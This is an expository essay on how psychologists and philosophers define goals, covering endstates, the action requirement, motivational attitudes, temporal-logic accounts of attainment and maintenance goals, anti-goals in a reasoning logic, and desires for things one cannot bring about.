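# What a Goal Is: Endstates, Motivational Attitudes and Interest Goals

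## The definition of a goal as an endstate that requires action

In the psychology of motivation, a goal is roughly what a person is trying to reach, such as a degree, a lower weight or an empty inbox. Psychologists use the concept to explain why people start on something, how hard they work at it and when they stop. Some psychologists define a person's goals as whatever the person wants to be the case, while others include only states of affairs that the person must act to bring about.

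Suppose a mother wants her son to pass his final school exam. She thinks about it at work, she is short with him when he goes out the night before, and the result will decide whether she enjoys her summer. Whether he passes is up to him. She can pay for a tutor and keep the house quiet, but if he knows the material he will pass without either. It is natural to call his passing one of her goals for the year, yet a definition that requires her own action does not obviously allow this. Under that definition, passing would be his goal, and she would at most have the goal of helping him.

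The 1985 chapter *From Wishes to Action*, by the German psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Julius Kuhl, defines a goal as a molar endstate that a person pursues and can attain only through their own actions. Most of the key terms in this definition are technical.

A *state* is a way the world, or part of it, can be, such as the window being shut or the son having a pass mark. It may hold now, later, or never. A goal is about a state, and a description of that state gives the goal's content.

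The term *molar* comes from a contrast between molar and molecular behaviour that the American psychologist Edward Tolman drew in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). Tolman's examples of molar behaviour included a rat running a maze and a man driving home to dinner. The muscle contractions and gland secretions that make up these acts are molecular. An endstate is molar if it is described in terms of whole purposeful acts and their outcomes. A shut window is a molar endstate, but an elbow bent to forty degrees while reaching for the handle is not. Someone who shuts the window by hand and someone who uses a pole reach the same molar endstate through almost entirely different movements.

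Tolman's term "molar" still allows a goal to be described at several levels. Gollwitzer (1990), in *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, distinguishes three levels at which people represent what they are pursuing: the details of the actions, the outcome they intend, and the consequences they expect from that outcome. When things go badly, people drop to a lower level. A student who began the evening working toward a place at medical school may by ten o'clock be trying to finish problem six. Both descriptions are molar by Tolman's standard, which excludes muscle movements but does not determine which of the larger descriptions gives the goal.

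An *endstate* is a state that completes a course of action, as the window being shut completes the action of shutting it. Gollwitzer notes that it is easy to judge whether an endstate has been reached when the outcome is a discrete performance, such as sending a friend a birthday present, and hard when the outcome can always be improved, such as being well prepared for a mathematics test. In the hard cases people may create an endpoint by setting themselves a stopping rule, such as working through the practice examples twice. Stopping rules do not work for every goal. The online textbook chapter *Motives and Goals*, from Noba, allows for goals that nobody ever fully completes, and eating healthily is an obvious one.

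Under the remaining part of the definition, the *action requirement*, something is a person's goal only if attaining it requires action by that person. This requirement excludes the mother's case. It also makes the concept of a goal depend on the concept of action, while Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), psychologists of the same school, define actions in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action* as all activities directed toward an intended goal. Together, the two definitions are circular. The circularity is probably harmless if one can say independently what it is to intend something, but even then neither concept can be used to explain the other from scratch.

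### From wish to act

Heckhausen and Kuhl wanted to explain how a wish becomes an intention and then an act. An *intention* here is a commitment to act or to a plan of action. Jutta Heckhausen's (2007) *The Motivation-Volition Divide and Its Resolution in Action-Phase Models of Developmental Regulation* describes their 1985 chapter as a first conceptual exploration of the relation between motivation, which concerns the choice of goals, and volition, which concerns their pursuit. She uses New Year's resolutions to illustrate why the two need separate treatment, since people choose these goals sincerely but few then act on them.

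In 1905 Narziss Ach had people practise pairs of nonsense syllables until the second followed the first by habit, and then told them to answer with a rhyme instead. He measured the strength of a person's resolve by the most practice it could overcome. Kurt Lewin replied in 1926 that a resolution gets its force from the needs behind it, and that effortful willing is rare. His criticism and the rise of behaviourism in America ended most research on the will for more than half a century.

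During that time the leading theories dealt with choice. John Atkinson's 1957 model computed a person's tendency to choose a task of a given difficulty, and Atkinson hoped that the same quantity would predict how hard the person then worked and how well he or she did. By Gollwitzer's account, experiments sometimes found the predicted effect on performance but more often did not. A theory in which motivation depends on the expectation of success also has trouble explaining why people often try harder when they meet an obstacle to a goal, because a setback should lower that expectation and therefore their motivation.

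Given this background, the action requirement looks less arbitrary than it does in the mother's case. Researchers who wanted to study what happens after a choice needed a word for the thing chosen, and "wish" already referred to what comes before the choice. Reserving "goal" for states a person must act to attain kept the definition focused on what they were studying.

This work led to the Rubicon model, which Heinz Heckhausen and Gollwitzer published in the years after 1985. It is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army when he committed himself to civil war. The model divides a course of action into four phases. In the first, a person has more wishes than anyone could act on and weighs them by desirability and feasibility. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer, feasibility depends partly on whether the person can obtain the outcome by his or her own activity. Even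 a desirable and feasible wish becomes a binding goal only when the person feels committed to attaining the end state it specifies. Achtziger and Gollwitzer call this a goal intention. The person then plans, acts, and finally compares the outcome with the intended end state. If they match, the goal is no longer active. If they do not, the person may lower the standard or try again.

In this model, a goal intention is about a state, such as having graduated, while what Gollwitzer calls a behavioural intention is about what the person will do and when, where and for how long. A person can hold a goal intention for years without having anything to do about it this week. The strength of the tendency to act on it at a given moment is the product of the person's commitment and the suitability of the present situation, and the person acts on whichever competing intention has the highest product.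 The action requirement therefore means that a goal belongs to a sequence that leads, if all goes well, to the person's own act, and a person can have a goal without currently acting on it.

In this scheme, the mother's desire counts as a wish. The outcome is as desirable as almost any could be, but her own actions can do little to bring it about, and she can make no decision that would turn it into a binding goal. It is unclear whether "wish" is a good enough name for something that occupies her for months, because the Rubicon model treats wishes mainly as candidates for goals, and hers may never be a serious candidate.

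### Other definitions

Most later definitions start from desire. James Austin and Jeffrey Vancouver, in their 1996 review *Goal Constructs in Psychology*, define goals as internal representations of desired states, which include outcomes, events and processes. These goals range from career success to the set point for body temperature, which the body mostly maintains without anything that counts as action. Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, in *The Goal Concept in Psychology* (2008), define a goal more strictly, as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. Pekrun (2023), in *Jingle-Jangle Fallacies in Motivation Science*, groups goals with wishes as mental representations of desired states, which are combined with a feeling of desire in most episodes of motivation.

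| Definition | What a goal is | Names an attitude? | Names an end? | Names the agent's own action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckhausen and Kuhl, 1985 | A molar endstate that the person pursuing it must act to attain | No, though "pursuing" hints at one | Yes | Yes |
| Austin and Vancouver, 1996 | An internal representation of a desired state | Yes, desire | No, a process will do | No |
| Elliot and Fryer, 2008 | A mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid | Yes, commitment | Partly, since the object may be something to avoid | Yes, through the commitment |
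| Pekrun, 2023 | A mental representation of a desired state | Yes, desire | No | No |

Only the 1985 definition does not explicitly include an attitude, a way in which the agent is for or against the state. The cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin later criticised this definition and made the attitude central. The definitions divide evenly on action. Elliot and Fryer do not say that attaining the object requires the agent to do anything, but a commitment to approach or avoid is a commitment to act, and the mother can hardly commit herself to her son's exam performance. A concept of goal is *narrow* if it includes the action requirement or a commitment to act. A *wide* concept lets an agent have goals that it neither pursues nor can pursue. Austin and Vancouver's definition and Pekrun's are both wide.

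Reference works also commonly use the wide wording. *Goals, Cognitive Aspects of* (2008), an entry in an encyclopedia of communication, defines a goal as a future state of affairs that a person wishes to attain or maintain. It adds that goals prompt planning and that planning is the basis for action. The entry treats action as a result of goals, not part of the definition, so it could be right about what goals usually do even if the mother's goal led to nothing.

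Pekrun also describes the jingle fallacy, in which one term covers different constructs, and the jangle fallacy, in which different terms cover the same one. His main example is "self-efficacy", which began as a person's expectation of managing one particular action and came to cover general confidence too. "Goal" looks like another example. In the Rubicon model, the central event is a wish becoming a binding goal. Pekrun's scheme puts wishes and goals in the same class and separates both from intentions, which represent desired *actions*. A finding about goals under one definition may therefore not hold under the other, even without any disagreement about the facts.

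### Three claims in one definition

The 1985 definition combines three claims that can be accepted or rejected separately: that the goal is the state, that the state is an end, and that the agent must act for it.

If *the goal is the state*, then a goal is out in the world, or would be if things went well. The mother and her son are then concerned with the same thing, his having passed. The other three definitions in the table place the goal in the head, as a representation, so there would be two goals with the same content, one in each of them. A behaviourist can reject both views. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) examines goals from the standpoint of behaviour analysis, where having a goal is something to understand as behaviour. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the question, since "her goal" can mean what she is aiming at or her aiming at it. The choice still matters, because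 a state by itself belongs to nobody, and anyone who identifies goals with states must explain what makes one of them *hers*. In Heckhausen and Kuhl's definition, that explanation has to come from the pursuing and the acting, because nothing else in it connects the state to a person.

The claim that *the state is an end* has difficulties regardless of who acts. A man who has reached his target weight and wants to stay there has no further state to reach, though keeping his weight down takes action. Agent theorists, who build formal models of goal-directed systems, call this a maintenance goal, which is to preserve a state that already holds. They distinguish it from an attainment goal, which is to bring about a state that does not yet hold. The encyclopedia entry covers both with its phrase about attaining or maintaining, but the 1985 definition, read strictly, covers only attainment. Activities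 that people do for their own sake do not fit the claim well either. Someone who sings for pleasure need not be trying to reach the end of the song, and Pekrun separates desired actions from desired states partly to accommodate such activities. Some of the appeal of "endstate" may come from the ambiguity of "end", which can mean a stopping point or a purpose that need not involve stopping.

Of the three clauses, *the agent must act for it* is the hardest to pin down. Suppose the school will not enter the boy for the exam without a parent's signature. His passing now requires an action by his mother, so the clause, read literally, no longer rules it out as a goal of hers. But nobody would think that signing the form made his success her goal. A stricter reading would require the agent's action to be enough to bring the endstate about, with a little cooperation from circumstances. That seems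 too strict, because passing might then not be the son's goal either, since an examiner has to mark the paper.

The definition also leaves unclear whether the requirement concerns the facts or the person's beliefs about them. Its wording suggests the facts, since the state either will or will not come about without the person's action. The Rubicon model instead uses expectations: before people commit themselves, they weigh whether they think their own activity can produce the outcome. The two readings differ when someone is mistaken. A man who walks up to an automatic door with his arm out may believe he has to push it open, when it would open for him anyway. On the factual reading, having the door open was never his goal, even though he was reaching out to open it.

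## Why a state alone is not a goal

Beaudoin held that a definition of goals needs an attitude as well as a state, and an example shows why. Three people share an office. Anna is about to record a lecture and wants the door shut. Ben panics in closed rooms and dreads it being shut. Chris has headphones on and does not care either way.

1. One agent can want a state that another dreads and a third is indifferent to, as Anna, Ben and Chris differ over the door's being shut at ten o'clock.
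2. The state is the same in all three cases. There is one door, and at ten it is either shut or not.
3. Having the door shut is a goal of Anna's, and not of Ben's or Chris's.
4. If the state by itself settled who had which goal, all three would have the same one.
5. So the state does not settle it, and what makes the shut door Anna's goal must be partly a fact about Anna.

A defender of the 1985 definition might reject step 2 because Anna may really want quiet and Ben may really dread confinement, which are different states. That may be right about their reasons, but the same argument then applies to those states. Somebody else may find quiet unbearable, and Anna herself may dread next year what she wants today.

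*The Guise of the Good* (Velleman, 1992) makes a similar point about how wants lead to action. A man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and looks. The proposition "I know the time" does not in itself favour looking, because the same proposition and belief would lead him to ignore the watch if he had an aversion to knowing the time. Velleman calls this for-or-against aspect of an attitude its valence.

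Heckhausen and Kuhl can still distinguish Anna from the others, because they define an endstate as one that a person *pursues*, and only Anna is getting up to shut the door. But pursuing a state must involve more than behaving in a way that brings it about, since Chris might lean back in his chair and knock the door shut. A standing tendency to produce the result is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that a woman with a stutter tends to act so as to stutter, which does not mean she wants to. The entry also reports Dennis Stampe's example of someone who foresees the result. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make her double fault, and her nerves then dispose her to serve that way.

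We have to add that the person acts because she is for the result to exclude these cases. "Pursuing" therefore brings in an unanalyzed attitude, which could be wanting, intending or something else. It also doesn't distinguish Ben from Chris. While the door is open, neither is pursuing anything, but Ben keeps glancing at it and Chris has forgotten it exists. We can distinguish all three by their *motivational attitudes*. A motivational attitude is an agent's being for or against a state in a way apt to influence the agent's thought, feeling or action.

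### Attitude, content and direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish an attitude from its *content*, the state or proposition that the attitude is about. Anna can believe that the door is shut, want it to be shut or regret that it is shut, and the content is the same each time. The content can be hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. "Nora wants tea" doesn't specify whether she wants to have a cup or drink one, or whether she wants this soon or just some day. If only drinking a cup soon would satisfy her, that is the content of her want.

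Beliefs have contents too, so something has to distinguish wanting the door shut from believing that it is shut. The usual answer is *direction of fit*, an idea that philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Anscombe was comparing a record with an intention or an order, and later writers extended the contrast to belief and desire. (In this literature "desire" often means any motivational state, as PhilPapers notes.) Mark Platts described the extended version, without endorsing it, as the view that beliefs should change to fit the world and that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires.

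Lloyd Humberstone (1992) tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with an analysis in terms of further intentions. On his account, someone who believes that the door is shut intends not to believe this if the door is open, and someone who wants the door shut intends that it be shut, given that she wants it. But an intention has the same direction of fit as a desire, so the analysis relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

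Michael Smith (1994) distinguished beliefs from desires by what each tends to do when a perception conflicts with it. Suppose the door looks open to Anna. If she believed it was shut, that belief tends to disappear, whereas a desire for it to be shut tends to last and disposes her to shut it.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to Smith's test on either reading of "perception". If perceiving that the door is open includes believing that it is open, Smith has used belief to explain belief. If the perception is only an appearance, his test gives wrong answers. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot dry road but still believes that the road is dry. Her belief survives the contrary appearance, which on Smith's test only a desire should do. Sue, another of their examples, supports whichever football team is winning. Her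 desire for a team to win disappears when the team starts to lose, so the test wrongly counts it as a belief.

One reply is to describe what beliefs and desires call for instead of what they tend to do. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) recommends this to Humeans. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, develops such an account after raising a problem for Humberstone similar to the one for Smith. Roughly, according to Gregory's formula, quoted by Paar (2025) in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a mental state is a desire that the door be shut if, when the door is not shut, the state gives the person a subjective reason to shut it. Sue's wish passes this test because it gave her such reasons for as long as she had it. The formula also doesn't mention perception, so the dilemma about perceptions does not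 arise in its original form.

Sobel and Copp's second argument, which is against all normative versions, is harder to answer. They think a state gives us reasons of a certain kind *because* it is a desire, much as a killing is wrong because of other facts about it. If so, the reasons cannot also be what makes it a desire. I think this is a serious objection to Gregory's formula as an account of what desires are. It is a much weaker objection to using the formula to tell desires from beliefs, which is all the argument about Anna, Ben and Chris requires.

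Sobel and Copp leave room for a functionalism in which belief and desire differ in many aspects of their roles rather than in a single direction of fit. That view would suit goals rather well. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to constraints in both directions, and goals seem to be an example. In the Rubicon model, commitment to a goal depends on its feasibility, and so on how the world is, even though the point of the commitment is to change the world.

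Direction of fit also doesn't distinguish Anna from Ben. The world can satisfy or frustrate both their attitudes, and neither person is merely recording whether the door is shut. Velleman describes the object of desire as something regarded as "to be made true", but Ben regards the door's being shut as something to be kept false. Any account of goals therefore needs valence as well as direction of fit.

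### "Goal" as a name for the attitude or for its object

So far the criticism may seem to be only about the word "goal," which, like "belief," can name either an attitude or its object. We say that a belief weakened over the years, meaning the believing, and that two people hold the same belief, meaning what they believe. Pointing out that a proposition believes nothing doesn't refute a logician who calls propositions beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists "having world conquest as one's goal" among the attitudes that philosophers group with desire. In that phrase, world conquest is the goal and *having* it as one's goal is the attitude. Heckhausen and Kuhl could reply that they were defining the object and that everyone knew there was an attitude toward it.

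This reply is right about the word "goal". The 1985 definition does not conflate a door with a state of mind, and the three-person argument does not prove that "goal" *means* an attitude.

But in the object use, a state is a goal only if it is related to someone in a certain way, just as a tree is a target only while someone is aiming at it. A definition of "target" has to include aiming, and a definition of "goal" in this sense has to include whatever relation makes a state somebody's goal. The 1985 definition's only word for that relation is "pursues", which raises the same problem whichever use of "goal" we adopt.

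A goal that someone reaches is a state, while a goal that weakens overnight is an attitude. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) gives formal rules for how software agents drop, abort, suspend and resume goals. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the attitudes on which programmers model such agents.) These operations don't apply to a state such as a door being shut. An agent can suspend its goal of shutting the door while the door stays as it was, so the suspended goal must be something in the agent.

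The charge that Heckhausen and Kuhl mistook a state for a goal fails once we separate the uses of "goal". Still, their definition leaves the crucial relation between the person and the state unanalysed, and a theory of how people manage their goals has to describe that attitude. The attitude also needs a content, and Beaudoin's own structured representation of a goal includes a description of the state.

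### Four goals about one door

In one morning, Anna and Ben have four different goals about a single state, the door's being shut. Before the recording, the door is open. Anna wants to bring this state about, which is an attainment goal, while Ben wants to prevent it, which is an avoidance goal. Once Anna has shut the door, she wants to keep it shut, which is a maintenance goal, and Ben now wants to end the state.

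Anna's second goal fits the word "endstate" less well than the dieter's goal in the last section. In the Rubicon model, a goal stops being active once the outcome matches the end state, and for Anna's maintenance goal they match from the start. If that match deactivated the goal, she would stop caring about the door just when she had most reason to guard it. A maintenance goal has to stay active while the world is as it should be, even if it requires only attention for long stretches.

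Anna wants an hour of quiet for her recording, so she needs the door to stay shut until the recording is over. Her goal could perhaps be described as an endstate in which the recording is over and the door has been shut throughout. That endstate is reached at a definite moment, but the moment matters only because it marks how long the quiet has to last. Some maintenance goals, such as a caretaker's goal that a fire door stay shut, have no time limit, so they can't be described this way.

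A maintenance goal can't be reduced to a string of attainment goals, one for each time the door comes open. Suppose the door swings open ten times during the recording and Anna shuts it each time. She has achieved every attainment goal in the string, but the recording is ruined. The string also leaves out anything she might do in advance, such as putting a chair against the door. Ben's avoidance goal can't be reduced to such a string either, because he has to act before the door shuts to succeed.

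The literature on software agents had so many variants of "goal" that van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) set out to give them some structure in *Goals in Agent Systems*. Harland and colleagues design their rules to cover both accomplishment goals and monitoring goals.

### Moving the attitude into the content

Perhaps Anna and Ben have the same attitude after all. Ben's dread of the door being shut might just be wanting it never to be shut. If every motivational attitude can be explained this way, wanting is the only one, and people's motivations differ only in what they want.

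Temporal logic makes the proposal exact. Treat time as a sequence of moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let *p* stand for "the door is shut", which is true at some moments and false at others. Write ¬*p* for "the door is not shut". Two operators do most of the work:

- ◇*p*, "eventually *p*", is true at a moment if *p* is true at that moment or at some later one.
- □*p*, "always *p* from now on", is true at a moment if *p* is true at that moment and at every later one.

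Each of the four goals then becomes a want with its own formula.

| Goal | Door at present | Content of the want | When success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it hold | Open | ◇*p* | As soon as the door shuts |
| Keep it holding | Shut | □*p* | At no moment, unless the goal has a term |
| Prevent it | Open | □¬*p* | At no moment, unless the goal has a term |
| End it | Shut | ◇¬*p* | As soon as the door opens |

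The formulas show that, despite their different names, preventing the door from being shut is the same as maintaining its being open, and ending its being shut is the same as attaining its being open. There are therefore two patterns, one for reaching a state and one for keeping it, and either can apply to *p* or to ¬*p*. The operators are also interdefinable, since □*p* is equivalent to ¬◇¬*p*. For example, the door is always shut if and only if it is never open.

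The notation also shows which goals can succeed together. If Anna wants ◇*p* and Ben wants ◇¬*p*, both can succeed, because the door can be shut for a while and then open. If Anna wants □*p*, Ben's ◇¬*p* is the negation of her content, so one of them must fail. We also have to be precise when using the notation, as we did with the question about Nora's tea. A door that slams and bounces open again makes ◇*p* true, but Anna would hardly be satisfied. Her content is closer to *p* U *r*, "*p* until *r*", where *r* stands for "the recording is over". This is true if *r* is true now or later and *p* is true at every moment before that.

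The formulas must leave out the second column of the table. Anna has an attainment goal only because the door is open now, but she does not *want* it to be open now. If the content of her goal were ¬*p* ∧ ◇*p* ("not shut now, and eventually shut"), she would want the door to be open now. The difference between attaining and maintaining therefore depends partly on what the agent wants and partly on the situation, or on what the agent believes about it.

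All this reduces the number of attitudes to one, but that one is still needed, because Anna can want □*p* while Ben fears it and Chris believes it (he thinks the hinge has jammed). The argument from one state and three attitudes works just as well when the state is a whole future history of the door.

A bolder proposal would also remove the remaining attitude, by replacing "Anna wants the door to be shut" with "Anna believes that it would be good for the door to be shut". The evaluation would then be part of what she believes. Velleman finds this strategy in Donald Davidson's discussion of a cook who adds sage to a stew. Nothing of interest follows from "I improve the taste" and "sage will improve the taste", so Davidson expresses the cook's desire as "it is desirable to improve the taste", from which the cook can reason to adding the sage. According to Miracchi and Carter, Timothy Williamson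 takes the related view that to desire something is to believe that it is good.

Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something's being worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that rats likewise seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good. It also reports that David Lewis used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to derive inconsistencies from the assumption that a rational person is motivated to make something true exactly to the degree that she believes it good. The inconsistencies arise because beliefs and desires change in different ways with new information. Others have defended versions of the idea that avoid these inconsistencies. The children and the rats seem to me to be the bigger problem for a general concept of goal, which ought to apply to creatures that want things without evaluating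 them.

The temporal formulas also omit *strength*. Anna would break off a phone call to shut the door. Dora, at the next desk, wants it shut as well but would not leave her chair. Both want ◇*p*, but Dora wants it less. Giving Dora the weaker content "the door is shut unless shutting it means getting up" would not capture this difference. That content would be satisfied if the door stayed open because nobody could be bothered to get up, yet Dora would still be mildly annoyed by the noise.

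On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, a person who believes she can satisfy either but not both is disposed to act on the first. Strength is therefore a comparison between attitudes, so the content of a single desire cannot specify it. Decision theorists derive strengths from a large set of these pairwise preferences. Similarly, a reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and those numbers are not part of the formulas that describe the outcomes.

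The other omission is *aversion*. Ella likes the office door open because she enjoys the traffic in the corridor. On the temporal account, she and Ben want the same thing, □¬*p*. But if the door stays open all day, Ella has had a pleasant day, while Ben has only avoided a bad one. If it shuts, she is disappointed and he panics. He watches for draughts and loose hinges, while she notices who is walking past. An aversion to a state and a wish for its opposite can therefore have exactly the same success conditions but affect thought and feeling differently. A recent proposal in logic addresses whether they also support different actions.

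### Anti-goals

Xu (2026) argues in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that a reasoning system should represent avoiding an event separately from pursuing its absence. The paper uses Non-Axiomatic Logic, which is designed for systems that must act with insufficient knowledge and resources. In this logic, each statement has a frequency, *w*⁺/*w*, and a confidence, usually *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w*⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement and *w* is the total amount for and against it. The system's desire for an event also has a frequency and a confidence, which measure how far the event leads to *D*, a stand-in for everything the system currently desires.

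Programmers who use this logic have commonly written "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu uses the example of a button and a light to show how that can go wrong. When the light is on, hurt follows pressing with frequency 0.7. Across all presses, "not hurt" follows with frequency 0.9. The system has the goal "not hurt" with frequency 1.0, and it treats whatever usually leads to a goal as a means to it, so it derives a goal of pressing with frequency 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. Its reason against pressing when the light is on has a frequency of only 0.7. So when the light is on, the system may press the button to avoid being hurt, even though pressing then tends to hurt it.

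Xu traces the mistake to two readings of "not hurt" as a goal. It can mean that the absence of hurt leads to what the system desires, in which case anything that produces that absence gains some support. It can also mean that hurt leads to the opposite of what the system desires. Xu represents this second meaning as an *anti-goal*, whose strength is an "aversion-value". Anti-goals spread to their causes just as goals do. If hurt is an anti-goal and pressing under the light leads to hurt, then pressing under the light becomes an anti-goal too. The fact that most presses cause no hurt no longer counts in favour of pressing.

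Avoidance sometimes does require action, so Xu adds an operation called "prevent". The system concludes that an action prevents an event only if the event happens without the action and does not happen with it. An anti-goal then becomes a goal of preventing the event. Ben could conclude that a wedge prevents the door from shutting if the door swings shut whenever he removes the wedge and stays open whenever he puts it back.

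Xu tested the rules in a small simulation of four cases: pressing to get food, not pressing to avoid hurt, pressing to avoid hurt, and not pressing so that food still comes. The system acted at random for 80 cycles to learn what followed what, then acted on what it had learned for another 80. It reached the expected decision in all four cases, and losses from hurt nearly stopped after the random phase. Xu wrote the rules to produce these decisions and did not run the older notation for comparison, so the simulation checks only that the rules work together. Xu also cites an experiment by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues, in which people were slower to learn to act to avoid punishment, and to hold back to get a reward, than to learn the other two combinations. Those are the two cases in which Xu's system has to learn about prevention first, although Xu acknowledges that the experimenters explain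 the difference by a very different mechanism.

It is unclear how much of the paradox is due to avoidance. Suppose a system wants daylight, and daylight usually follows pressing the button because someone presses it every night before going to bed. The rule that caused the trouble with "not hurt" would also give this system a goal of pressing the button, even though wanting daylight involves no negation. The problem seems to come at least partly from treating whatever usually precedes a wanted event as a means to it, without checking what would happen otherwise. Xu's own test for prevention includes this check, and a system that applied it to ordinary goals might avoid the paradox without anti-goals.

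Xu's aversion-value is the desire-value with the evidence for and against swapped, so it doesn't give aversion a scale of its own either. A desire with frequency 0.8 is automatically an aversion with frequency 0.2. This handles indifference well, because Chris, who has no evidence either way, gets a confidence of zero. Someone who craves quiet but panics in closed rooms, with nine pieces of evidence on each side, gets a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 18/19, or about 0.95. But a person with a settled lukewarm attitude could get the same two numbers, so they don't distinguish that attitude from two strong, opposing ones.

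One could still try to explain the difference between Ben and Ella by content alone. Xu treats having an event as an anti-goal as equivalent to having the goal of preventing it. Ben's aversion would then be a want with the content "I prevent the door from being shut", while Ella's want has the content "the door is never shut". But this distinguishes them only by including Ben's own action in what he wants. The equivalence is also hard to apply to events he can't prevent, such as a power cut that would lock every door in the building, which he may still dread.

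## Wanting what one cannot bring about

Ben may dread both an office door closing and a power cut that would lock it, but he can prevent only the first, by wedging the door open. Aristotle's distinction between wish and choice in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* bears on this difference. He argues that choice cannot be a kind of wish, because people wish for things that nobody can choose. These include impossible things, such as immortality, and possible things that their own efforts could never bring about, such as a particular actor or athlete winning a competition. A person chooses only what he thinks his own efforts could bring about, and anyone who claimed to have chosen something impossible would sound silly.

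The 1985 definition of a goal left it unclear whether the action requirement concerns the facts or the person's beliefs about them. As the word "thinks" shows, Aristotle makes choice depend on the beliefs, so the man who walks up to an automatic door with his arm out can choose to open it.

Aristotle says that wish relates to ends and choice to means. We wish to be healthy, and we choose the acts that will make us healthy. A patient who takes his pills and walks three miles a day is pursuing his health, yet health is still what he wishes for. Aristotle's wishes therefore include ends that people work toward as well as ends they can do nothing about, so his distinction between wish and choice does not by itself show that goals must be within the agent's power.

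### Four kinds of inability

An agent may be unable to bring a state about for very different reasons:

- The state is beyond the agent's power now. A prisoner in a locked cell wants to be free, and somebody may yet unlock the door.
- It is beyond the agent's power always. A woman wants the sun to shine on her village on a certain day a thousand years from now.
- It concerns something already settled in the past. A music lover wants Mozart to have lived into his late seventies.
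- It is logically impossible. A student wants pi to be a rational number, one that a fraction of two whole numbers could express exactly.

An agent can be wrong about whether he can bring about what he wants. Thomas Hobbes wanted to square the circle and spent years trying, but the task is logically impossible, as mathematicians proved two centuries after his death. An outcome can also be settled before the agent knows what it is. A boy who has just left an exam may want very much to have got the last question right. He can look up the answer, but he cannot change what he wrote.

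Some states are possible, but it is logically impossible for a particular person to bring them about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. A candidate who secures the decision by lobbying has not got what she wanted, because the decision depended on what she did.

### The dispositional theory of desire

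These cases are a problem for a widely held theory of desire. According to Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, most contemporary philosophers who ask how desires explain actions think that desires are dispositions, and that they explain actions as other dispositions explain their manifestations. A man's desire for water explains why he goes to the tap in the same way that a glass's fragility explains why it breaks. In Robert Stalnaker's version, from *Inquiry* (1984), to desire *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring *p* about if one's beliefs were true.

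The clause about beliefs covers cases where the person is mistaken. Suppose a man presses the call button of a broken lift. Pressing it does not bring the lift, but it would if his beliefs about the lift were true, so the formula correctly counts him as wanting the lift to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar formula, in which a person who desires *p* is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring *p* about.

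The prisoner is only a mild problem for the theory, because a disposition can exist without showing itself, as sugar is soluble even in a dry bowl. Milligan (2007) says much the same in *Whimsical Desires* about people with paralysis, who are frustrated partly because they have dispositions that lead to no action. The prisoner does not push a door he believes is locked, but he believes a key would open it, and he would pick one up if a guard dropped it. His beliefs connect at least one kind of act with being free, which is enough to satisfy Stalnaker's formula.

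The woman who wants sunshine in a thousand years has no such belief. If she is right that nothing she does will affect the weather that day, then by Stalnaker's formula she does not desire the sunshine. The encyclopedia's variant, read literally, implies that she wants both sunshine and rain. She believes no action is likely to bring sunshine, so she is trivially disposed to take every such action, just as a man without children has trivially remembered all his children's birthdays. The same holds for rain, and for everyone else who thinks the weather that day is beyond all influence. A defender can block this result by requiring at least one action that the person believes would help, but then she wants neither sunshine nor rain.

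A good enough engineer might persuade the woman that a machine could control the distant weather. It would be harder to persuade the music lover that he could help Mozart, because he would have to believe in time travel or in a God who answers prayers about the past. Milligan bases his argument on a person who believes in neither and still wants the past to have been different.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept that such a case involves no desire. In their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), they hold that a person desires *p* only if there is some kind of act that she does not think useless for bringing *p* about. She need not believe that any act would work, so a prisoner who is unsure whether another letter to the parole board would help still meets this condition. The music lover knows that nothing he does will lengthen Mozart's life, so on their view he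 can wish that Mozart had lived longer but cannot desire it.

Stalnaker's formula itself starts to fail in the case of pi. Suppose the student believes that a sufficiently clever proof would make pi rational. Under the formula, his desires depend on what his actions would bring about if his beliefs were true, but they cannot all be true. On a standard treatment of conditionals, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Any action of his would then bring about every outcome if his beliefs were true, so he would count as having every desire. The same problem arises for anybody who holds one mathematically false belief, which is nearly everybody, so a defender of the formula needs some way to set such beliefs aside regardless of this example.

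If the student understands the mathematics, he, like the woman, thinks that nothing he could do would help. Aristotle gives a similar example in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Nobody deliberates about whether the diagonal and side of a square have a common measure, because the answer never changes. This explains why the student makes no plans, but it does not show that he has stopped wishing.

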